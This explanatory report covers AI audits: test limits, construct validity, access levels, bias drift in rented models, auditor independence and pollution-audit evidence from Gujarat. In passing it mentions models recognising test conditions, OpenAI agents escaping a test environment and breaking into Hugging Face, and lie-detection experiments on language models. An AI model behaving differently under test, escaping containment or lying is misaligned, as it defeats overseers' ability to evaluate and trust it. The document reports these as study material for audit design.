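A tester could start with a more favourable opinion of the software, based on the quality of the engineering or the record of earlier products. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that 1,000 hours of testing could justify the conclusion that the software had an even chance of running for a million hours only if the tester essentially believed it beforehand. Past success gives limited support to such a belief. If a development method had produced ten successes in ten attempts, and the tester knew nothing else,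 the chance of success on the next attempt would be 11 in 12.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the available evidence. Some readers had taken the earlier paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also noted that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking of results accounted for a larger share of the uncertainty. A chatbot developer may be able to afford 30 million automated tests, but would still have to show that the questions resemble real ones and that the marking is accurate to within a few errors in 30 million.

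### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Running more tests does not help if they measure the wrong thing. AS 2315 gives the accounting example that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reliably reveal debts missing from the books. Psychologists use the more general term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

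Suppose the hiring vendor reports that its tool is 90% accurate, meaning that 90% of its recommendations matched recruiters' past decisions. The test measures agreement with recruiters, who may have chosen badly. To find out whether the tool identifies good workers, an auditor would need to know how applicants later performed, and employers have that information only for the people they hired.

Many AI tests have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for language models. Only 53% of the publications presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When creators defined what their benchmark measured, the definition was contested in almost half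 of cases, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same publication agreed only moderately.

Reusing an existing exam to test a model can cause problems that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues point out that mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on such an exam and still struggle with the larger numbers in an employer's payroll.

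One remedy is to look for abilities that explain results across many benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that two existing statistical methods tended to measure model size instead, so a supposed measure of reasoning might mostly show which developer had built the larger system. Kearns's method separates size from ability and was better at predicting scores on benchmarks it had not used. That is some evidence of validity, although predicting scores on another benchmark is easier than predicting performance at work.

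Some models can also recognise test conditions, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What different kinds of access support

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the developer lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, and later writers have widely used these categories.

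| Access | What the auditor can use | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs in tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How likely a rare output is |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, with the ability to train it further | Whether the model has hidden abilities or internal signs of a problem |
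| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | How the developer built the system, and whether it had trained on the test questions |

Casper and colleagues argued that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions. They gave the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political opinions. An auditor limited to queries could only try many conversations and look for flattery, but one with access to the model's internals could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

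*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that audits need at least black-box access. Queries produce evidence about the actual system and let an auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. The same test can also work after the developer redesigns the model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

Auditors do not always get even the minimum. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could not test how it would behave in new circumstances.

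Time and background information also matter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines them with model access in three levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AALs describe how much confidence an audit supports. Charnock and colleagues expect fuller access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because evaluators can use stronger methods and repeat doubtful tests. In practice, two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

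Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps by simulating three kinds of audit. They trained small detection programs to act as auditors and varied the programs' access, number of queries and size.

- **Estimating a gap between groups.** More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the detection program was reasonably large. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.
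- **Catching a developer that substitutes answers.** The simulated developer returned the model's answer to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the detectors did no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Full access to the internals raised the average to about 0.7.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** Detectors that had 100 conversations and one internal layer of the model scored 0.92, slightly better than those with 3,000 conversations and no internal access (0.90). With the most data and access, they scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types.

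An auditor checking the hiring tool for bias should therefore probably ask for more applications before asking for the weights. Access to the internals matters much more if the auditor suspects that the vendor is tampering with the answers. The lie detectors also had a construct validity problem, because they seemed to test for lying in general but were partly detecting one kind of lie.

The exact numbers may not carry over to real audits, because the simulated classifiers took only five inputs and the researchers could train their detectors on cases where they already knew the right answer. But the results qualify the view of Brundage and colleagues that third parties may need grey-box or white-box access for high-stakes questions, since how much access is enough depends on the claim as well as the stakes.

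### Can materiality and audit risk have numbers?

Brown left open how an auditor should judge a published ratio of 83% when repeated runs give ratios from 78% to 84%. The vendor could solve part of this problem by stating how much variation the claim allows. For example, it could claim that at least 95 of every 100 runs on the same applications give a ratio of 80% or more. A single run at 78% would then not make the claim a misstatement, but ten such runs in every 100 would.

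An auditor can base the number of tests on the rate of harmful errors that users would tolerate. Suppose an employer receives 50,000 applications a year and would accept the tool discarding at most five because it misread the file. To support that rate of 0.01%, an auditor would need about 30,000 tests without such an error. Under AS 2315, by contrast, a rate of 5%, or even 10% or more, may be tolerable when auditors test a company's controls. A control failure such as a missing signature on an invoice often does no harm, but few people would accept a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to 5% of patients.

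Accountants can add errors together because they measure them in money, but AI failures have no common unit. Nobody can say how many rude replies are as serious as one recommendation of a dangerous dose. Auditors would therefore need a separate limit for each kind of failure, defined precisely enough that two people would count the same cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates a separate failure rate and expected number of incidents for each definition of failure.

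The terms of the audit risk formula are harder to estimate. An auditor who samples at random can calculate detection risk. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, for example, 3,000 tests have a 5% chance of finding no failures. But this calculation doesn't account for unrealistic test questions or marking errors. To estimate inherent risk, an auditor would want a record of how similar systems have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

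Control risk is easy to underestimate when a model and its filter fail on the same prompts. Suppose the model writes dangerous answers to 1% of prompts, and the filter misses 1% of dangerous answers in its own separate tests. If the two failures were independent, users would see dangerous answers to 0.01% of prompts. But if the filter misses half of the dangerous answers this model writes, the rate is 0.5%, or 50 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem with backup software, where programs written by separate teams often fail on the same difficult inputs. The auditor should therefore test the filter on dangerous answers that the model actually wrote.

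With these limits in mind, some AI claims can support the accountants' levels of assurance and others cannot.

| Claim | Level the evidence could support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last year, the tool recommended women at 83% of the rate for men | Reasonable | The auditor can recalculate the ratio from complete logs |
| Version 4 gives a defined wrong answer to fewer than 0.1% of the questions users sent in May | Reasonable | The auditor can draw a random sample from May's logs, run it and check the marking |
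| The developer ran a named test as described and obtained the published score | Reasonable or limited | The auditor can repeat the whole test, or question staff and repeat a small part |
| The model cannot give significant help with new cyberattacks | Limited at most | Even with a written definition of "significant help", more skilled testers might succeed |
| The system will cause a catastrophe in fewer than one in a billion uses | None from testing alone | Nobody can run enough realistic tests |
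| The system is safe | None | The claim has no suitable criteria |

An auditor can turn an open range of uses into a closed one by limiting the claim to May. The questions people asked that month are a fixed set, like the entries in a ledger, even though the model's answers to them may vary. The conclusion is narrower as a result, because it doesn't cover questions that people first ask in June.

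When there is too little evidence to support a conclusion, the IAASB's standards let an auditor withdraw, where the law allows, instead of disclaiming a conclusion. A developer could still publish the results of its 3,000 tests, with the method and the 0.1% bound, and let readers decide whether up to 10,000 failures a day would be acceptable.

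## How long does an audit conclusion stay true?

People who read an audit of May's questions will be using the system in June or later, when the audit's conclusion may no longer hold. This is less of a problem for company accounts because they describe a period that has ended. If a company had £2 million in the bank on 31 December, nothing it does the following June can change that balance.

The IAASB's standards require auditors to look for events between the end of the period and the date of their report that affect the accounts, such as a customer that owed the company money in December going bankrupt in January. Auditors can stop looking once they have signed the report, but they must respond if they learn of a fact that might have changed it. The standards do not require them to announce when the report is no longer a good guide to the company.

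An employer who buys the hiring tool in June has to use last year's 83% as a forecast of how the tool will treat applicants in July. The temporal validity of an audit result is the period during which it still describes the system it names. Even for a report without errors, that period could end the day after publication if the vendor released a new version of the tool that day.

Investors also use old accounts to make forecasts, but listed companies publish new ones regularly. In the United States, they must announce major events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, usually within four business days. An employer has no comparable source of news about the model inside its hiring tool, even though New York's law lets it rely on a bias audit for a year.

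### Repeating an audit after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same bias audit on commercial language models three times in 13 months to find out whether a year is too long. Each model acted as a venture capital investor who read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer.

The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names, half of them female, came from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the comparison universities were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Pairing each name with each university gave 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run.

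| Date | What Facchini tested | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Four models on one pitch | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | Six models on the same pitch | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | Six models on six pitches | 194,400 |

The requests totaled 248,400. The 2026 prompts exactly matched a stored copy of the 2025 prompts, so a change in wording could not explain a change in the answers.

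Only one of the four original models was still available in the same way a year later. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-use service on 14 May 2026. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. An investment fund using any of these three under a one-year certificate from September 2025 would have lost access to the model with more than three months left on the certificate.

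The survivor was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Facchini requested both times by its dated version name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down this version on 14 January 2027.

#### The premium for an elite university

On the pitch first used in 2025, every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run. Facchini measured this premium as the difference between the average offers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the offers varied. On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. GPT-4.1's premium was 0.47 in 2025, or about €17,000 per founder, and 0.37 a year later, or about €13,000.

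In the October test, Facchini checked whether the premium depended on the original pitch, which was for a language-learning tool, by adding pitches from logistics, finance, climate technology, health and online retail. The premium passed a strict statistical test in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium on the climate technology pitch was slightly below zero. The premium averaged 0.49 across all 36 combinations.

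Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success in business. The study tracked this premium because it was large enough to follow over time. Smaller effects may not last as long. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names a premium of 0.30 over those with White American names, and in 2026 that premium was zero.

#### How strong the evidence of change is

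Facchini tested whether nine effects had changed in GPT-4.1, including those of gender, origin and university. Taken together, the effects had changed. Differences this large would appear in only about one in 200 such comparisons if nothing had changed. None of the nine changes passed the strictest test on its own, including the fall in the elite premium and the loss of the French premium, so we can't say with confidence which effects changed.

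That test treats the 36 names as the sample rather than the thousands of answers, because asking about the same name again reveals little about other names. An auditor who counted every answer as independent would report with confidence that the elite premium had shrunk, while a stricter auditor would find the evidence insufficient.

A repeat test in October gave GPT-4.1 a premium of 0.38, almost the same as in September, so the change over the year is less likely to be ordinary variation between runs. But the finding that a model changed under an unchanged name still comes from only one model in one setting. In 2025, Facchini also did not record which model the service reported using, so identifying the model in that run as GPT-4.1 depends on the program that sent the requests.

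Earlier research is mixed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose work Facchini cites, found that the way GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions changed substantially between March and June 2023. Another team found that GPT-3.5's responses on 18 common biases in managers' decisions were largely consistent between an early and a late version. Some claims about a model may therefore still hold after a year, while others may not.

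### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a system can change while its customer does nothing. In version drift, the model stays the same but the developer changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the developer removes the model or puts a different one behind the same name. Brundage and colleagues' configuration drift also covers changes made by the company that builds the product.

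Version drift and product drift both have documented cases. Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. An audit of 3.7 completed in September would have described a model that customers could no longer reach by that name.

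GPT-4.1's answers may have changed because OpenAI altered its infrastructure or because it replaced the model. An outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell which, and Facchini found no document that settles the question. An employer relying on an old audit needs to know about the change more than its cause, but an investigator trying to prevent a recurrence would need to know the cause.

#### When the bias moves

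A replacement model can show the same bias in a different decision. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded founders from elite universities at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders. Among those it funded, elite founders received about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor reduced the difference in amounts to about €9,000 but widened the gap in funding rates to 33 points. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

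Mistral's results show how the choice of measure can mislead in the other direction. On Facchini's scale, the premium more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. In euros, it fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scale divides the premium by the spread of the offers, which was much smaller for the new model. An auditor who used one measure in 2025 and the other in 2026 could report a misleading trend.

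Something similar happened on ride-sharing platforms. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, Mejia and Parker (2021) no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but did find it in the cancellations that followed. Re-auditing with last year's criteria will therefore miss some changes, so a good re-audit should also examine neighbouring decisions. For the hiring tool, that could mean checking who appears on the first page of results as well as who gets a recommendation.

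In Facchini's comparisons between old and new models, the new DeepSeek, Mistral and Google models were tested a year after the old ones, so the passage of time and the change of model could both have contributed to any differences. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day. They differed in their overall pattern of effects, but the difference in their elite premiums was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

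### How much notice customers get

The developers choose the dates of these changes. Facchini examined the public documents of five developers and Together AI on 29 October 2026, coding 43 passages with help from a language model. The table shows how much notice each company says it will give before withdrawing a generally available model, and what it did for the models in the study.

| Company | Minimum notice stated | What happened |
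|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement of the model tested |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks | Only a removal date listed for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

No company promised a full year's notice. Only OpenAI's and Mistral's practice could be compared with a stated minimum, and each gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either applied.

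These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. None of the standard contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and all reserved a right to change or discontinue the service. Large customers may have privately negotiated better contracts, which Facchini could not examine.

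A customer could also receive every retirement notice it was due and still not hear about version drift. Anthropic promises to keep its fixed versions the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini explains the results with a theory of evidence anchoring, which is based on two questions about any audit result: whether the property the auditor measured belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and who controls changes to the model.

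A fault in one developer's filter may disappear when the model is replaced, but a bias that many models absorb from similar training data will probably remain. It also matters who controls the model, because a company that runs its own knows when it has changed something and can arrange a new audit, while a company that rents one may not know that it has changed.

On this theory, a class-wide bias in a rented model persists when the developer changes the model, but the earlier measurement of that bias is no longer valid. The company using the model cannot tell from the old report or the new model's answers that this has happened. It must then answer for a system it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer exist.

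Facchini tested only this combination, so the other three remain theoretical. Facchini also reports that most of the hypotheses took their current form after the September 2026 results were in. The exception is the prediction that the elite premium would hold across different pitches, because Facchini fixed its direction before the October test.

One remedy that follows from the theory is to audit the class, by testing every successive model from a developer for the same bias. The result would still hold after any one model was retired. This would have worked for the direction of the elite premium, which was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, but not for its size, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

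The hiring vendor's claim depends on the size of the gap between men's and women's scores. At the default threshold, where the tool recommends 36% of men, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations gives the familiar ratio of 83% between women's and men's recommendation rates. A gap of 0.88 would lower it to about 30%. An employer who knew only that models of this class tend to favour men would have useful information, but could not tell whether the next model would meet an 80% criterion.

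### Matching reviews to the speed of change

A company's board may change its risk policy once a year, while its engineers change the software every day. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions about frontier AI could become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to review each part of a company at a rate that fits how fast it changes. Applied to the hiring tool, their scheme might look like this:

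| What changes | Example | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Who answers for bias at the vendor | In a periodic audit, perhaps yearly |
| In steps | A new model or a serious complaint | After each event |
| All the time | Settings, applicants and the tool's answers | By continuous automated checks |

They would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it remains valid. If a key assumption fails, the finding should lapse automatically. The auditor of the hiring tool could write that the conclusion applies to version 4 with the default threshold and lapses if the vendor changes the underlying model. The warehouse company that raised its threshold would then have known from the report that the 83% figure no longer applied to it.

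A lapse clause works only if someone notices that its condition no longer holds. The vendor knows when it releases version 5, but only the employer may know that its recruiters have changed the threshold, and only the developer may know that it has changed a filter. Even if the auditor writes excellent conditions, an expired certificate could stay on the vendor's website because nobody reported the change.

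#### Version records and triggered audits

Facchini wants every response from a model to identify the version that produced it. Without such a record, Facchini could not be sure which model had answered in 2025. Developers would have to supply the record and vendors store it, so that an auditor could check whether the model in use is the one covered by the audit report.

A version label won't reveal every change in a model. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini ran each test only once on each date, and so could not say whether the model had changed or its results merely varied between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was erratic enough that its premium moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run.

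Facchini therefore also recommends that companies using rented models do the following:

- request a fixed version where the developer offers one
- treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit
- test the decision as well as any score or amount attached to it
- keep the exact prompts and scoring rules, so that a change in the test does not look like a change in the model.

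Vendors could adopt most of this list now. Triggered audits also depend on developers, because a vendor cannot react to a change it hasn't heard about. Facchini would require developers to announce changes, which would probably take new law or much stronger contracts. A vendor that does not want to wait can run a model with published weights on its own computers. The vendor then controls when the model changes, but has to maintain it and perhaps accept a less capable one.

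#### Continuous auditing

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki argued in *Continuous auditing of artificial intelligence* (2022) that periodic audits are poorly suited to systems that change. According to Facchini, they proposed a near-real-time check that runs inside the organisation operating the system. Other researchers have suggested fairness tests that run whenever engineers change a machine learning system. A company that rents its model from a developer would need to run these tests whenever the developer changes it, or often enough to catch unannounced changes.

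Frequent testing creates false alarms. Suppose the vendor tests its tool for a gap between men and women every week, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if the tool treated both equally all year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

The vendor could lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% per test, or about 5% over the year. But to keep an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the women's rate from 30% to 27%, it would need about 7,700 applications from each sex every week, up from 3,550. The vendor could reach these numbers cheaply with test applications, though they might not resemble those of real applicants. Continuous checks are therefore better at catching large, sudden changes than at confirming that a gap remains small.

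### Quarterly retesting under AIUC-1

A certificate under AIUC-1, a commercial standard for AI agents, lasts 12 months, but the holder must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a company that holds one. The standard comes from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), some of whose staff were among Brundage's co-authors. It covers concerns including security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body working with AIUC.

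In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification that the two organisations call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A podcast listed in the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic accounting has arrived* calls the combination "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1". SOC 2 is the AICPA's existing type of report on how a service company protects its customers' data and systems.

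Quarterly tests shorten the time a certificate can stay wrong. If a model changes on a random day, the next quarterly test will come about six weeks later on average, compared with six months for a yearly one. But a developer that switches models the day after a test could leave customers with an outdated result for almost three months. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 only 24 days after Facchini had tested 3.7.

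The findings behind a certificate also go out of date at different rates. A review of who is responsible for incidents may hold for a year, while a test of whether the agent leaks customer data may no longer be valid after the agent's next update. The certificate's expiry date alone doesn't show which findings still hold, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results and check which agent, model version and connected tools the testers examined.

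### EU and American rules for modified systems

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after it has gone on sale or into use. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's main requirements or changes its intended purpose. Most hiring tools count as high-risk, and their providers generally carry out the assessment themselves.

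When an AI system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and described in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the Act doesn't require a new assessment for them. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for hiring tools. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The duties would not have applied to Facchini's test in any case, because choosing companies to invest in is not on the list of high-risk uses.

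Facchini notes that a vendor that builds a high-risk tool on a rented model has to monitor the tool, while the developer keeps control of the model. Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to that model. A new filter might alter the hiring tool's ratio enough to affect compliance, but the vendor could not arrange a new assessment until its own monitoring detected the difference.

In the United States, the makers of medical devices can get permission for future changes in advance. Under a law from December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan has three parts:

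1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop and test them, including the results a change must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes may still need one.

A similar plan would suit a hiring vendor that retrains its tool every quarter. The vendor might promise to test each new version on 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and to keep the old version unless the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies above 80%. An auditor could approve the plan once, then check each quarter that the vendor had followed it. The audit conclusion would last longer because it would cover the procedure for changing the tool as well as the current version.

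Both approaches reward companies that can predict their own changes. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the changes happen, while most providers of hiring tools under the EU Act would assess their own plans. Neither approach works well for a vendor that rents its model from another company, because the vendor cannot write a plan for changes that the other company has yet to decide on.

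### Does continuous auditing turn the auditor into a manager?

An accountant might object that an auditor who watches a system every day is doing the vendor's job, since managers are responsible for noticing when their product goes wrong. If the auditor sends an alert each time the hiring tool's ratio falls, and the vendor fixes the tool in response, the auditor has become one of the vendor's controls. The same auditor would then have to judge at the end of the year whether those controls worked.

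In the earlier example of the audit risk formula, inherent risk was 80%, control risk 50% and detection risk 12.5%, which gave an audit risk of 5%. Suppose the vendor comes to rely on the auditor's alerts and stops reviewing its own figures. Control risk then rises to 100%. If the auditor is no better at finding errors than before, audit risk doubles to 10%, even though someone now checks the tool every day.

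One reply is to have the vendor run the continuous checks and the auditor test whether they work, for example by secretly feeding in a batch of applications with a known bias and seeing whether anyone raises an alarm. Under the definitions used here, what Minkkinen and colleagues call continuous auditing would be monitoring, because the organisation does it to itself, and the audit would be the independent examination of that monitoring. This protects the auditor's independence but brings back the weakness of indirect verification, since the auditor may miss whatever the vendor's checks were not designed to find.

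The auditor can instead run separate tests and report the results without advising on repairs or approving releases. The vendor would still have to run its own checks, and the auditor could report any failure to do so as a fault. If employers or a regulator receive the results at the same time as the vendor, the vendor cannot use the auditor as a private quality department.

The objection has more force when an auditor can stop a release, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Such an auditor shares in a decision that normally belongs to managers. Supporters could answer that a building inspector can halt construction without becoming the builder. The comparison holds if the auditor applies criteria fixed in advance and the company alone decides how to meet them, but it is weaker if the auditor must negotiate what is good enough.

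Even a strictly separate auditor can become less effective by testing too often. A vendor that sees the results every day can learn which applications the auditor uses and adjust the tool until it does well on them. A continuous auditor could guard against this by publishing overall results promptly, keeping the test applications private and replacing some of them each month. A change in the results might then come from the new applications instead of the tool. Running the old and new sets together for a month would show how much of the change came from the new applications and how much from the tool.

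## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditors?

An auditor who stays out of a vendor's management decisions may still depend on the vendor for income. In AI, as in finance, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The international ethics code for accountants requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing improperly influences their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that improper influence is unlikely. If the hiring tool's auditor were married to the vendor's chief executive, the audit might still be honest, but an employer reading the report could not tell whether it was.

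When the client pays, the auditor has a financial incentive to give a clean opinion. Suppose a vendor's audit earns the audit firm £10,000 in profit a year, and the vendor would stay for ten years if it liked the results but leave after an adverse conclusion. An honest adverse conclusion could then cost the firm £100,000. If a false clean opinion has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty exceeds that loss only when the penalty is above £2 million (0.05 × £2 million = £100,000). If someone re-checks half of the firm's audits and always spots a false opinion, a penalty above £200,000 is enough. Most auditors probably don't calculate this way, but readers know the incentive exists.

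The ethics code also limits how much an auditor may depend on one client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm needs extra safeguards, and after five years it must normally resign. A large accounting firm could audit an AI developer without coming near that limit. A specialist that worked only for the six leading American AI companies, and charged each the same amount, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is above the 15% threshold.

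METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by taking no payment. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to grant it access, and it might not be invited back after a harsh report. It also needs funding, often from donors, who may have their own views about AI.

### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means choosing the auditor most likely to give a favourable conclusion. Suppose any one auditor has a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful claim by the hiring vendor. If the vendor can sound out four auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one will accept it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). An employer would see only the favourable report.

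Opinion-shopping is hard to prove because nobody sees the opinion that a different auditor would have given. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used a statistical model to estimate those opinions for British companies. Earlier researchers had concluded that shopping did not work because companies that changed auditors did not get noticeably better opinions afterwards. But Lennox estimated that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch, since a company can shop by keeping a lenient auditor as well as by dismissing a strict one.

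X replaced FTI with BDO after rejecting FTI's recommendations under the Digital Services Act. This fits the pattern of shopping for a favorable auditor, although companies also change auditors over cost or quality. The New York employers that paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it could more easily have sought a second one, since outsiders did not know that the first existed. A public register could expose such shopping if auditors had to enter each engagement before starting work.

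### What finance changed after Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and Andersen did not survive the scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, changed the relationship between American listed companies and their auditors:

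- Independent directors, not managers, appoint the auditor and set the fee.
- The auditor may not sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems.
- The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years.
- A member of the audit team who takes a senior finance job at the client generally disqualifies the firm for a year.
- A new oversight board, the PCAOB, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

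Companies must also disclose certain disagreements with a departing auditor, who can respond in public. The European Union goes further and makes listed companies change audit firms, generally after ten years, but the company still pays the auditor under both systems.

Even with these safeguards, PCAOB inspectors found in 2023 that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. In 2024, the rate fell to 39% overall and to 20% at the four largest firms. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. An opinion can also be correct even if the auditor lacked enough evidence for it.

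In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred BF Borgers, which audited hundreds of small listed companies. It found that the firm had broken auditing standards in work behind more than 1,500 filings and had recorded planning meetings that never took place. The rules did not prevent this, but a regulator had the power to inspect the firm's files and end its business, and no regulator has comparable power over AI auditors.

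Accountants are still revising their independence rules. Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, reports that the American Institute of CPAs is considering how private equity and technology affect auditor independence. Private equity funds have bought stakes in accounting firms, so an auditor and its client could share an investor. AI auditors could face a similar conflict if a developer's investors also invested in its auditor.

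### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to commission a yearly pollution audit for the state regulator, and each hired its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

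The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

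Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. The trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks, or how much central payment would achieve alone.

### What carries over to AI

The design would suit hiring tools well because many employers need the same kind of audit and a second auditor can recalculate a ratio from the same logs. New York could collect a fee from each covered employer, assign an auditor by lot and pay for a second calculation in one in ten audits. If the auditor reported to the city first, an employer could no longer hide a bad result. The city would still have to find the employers that never commissioned an audit.

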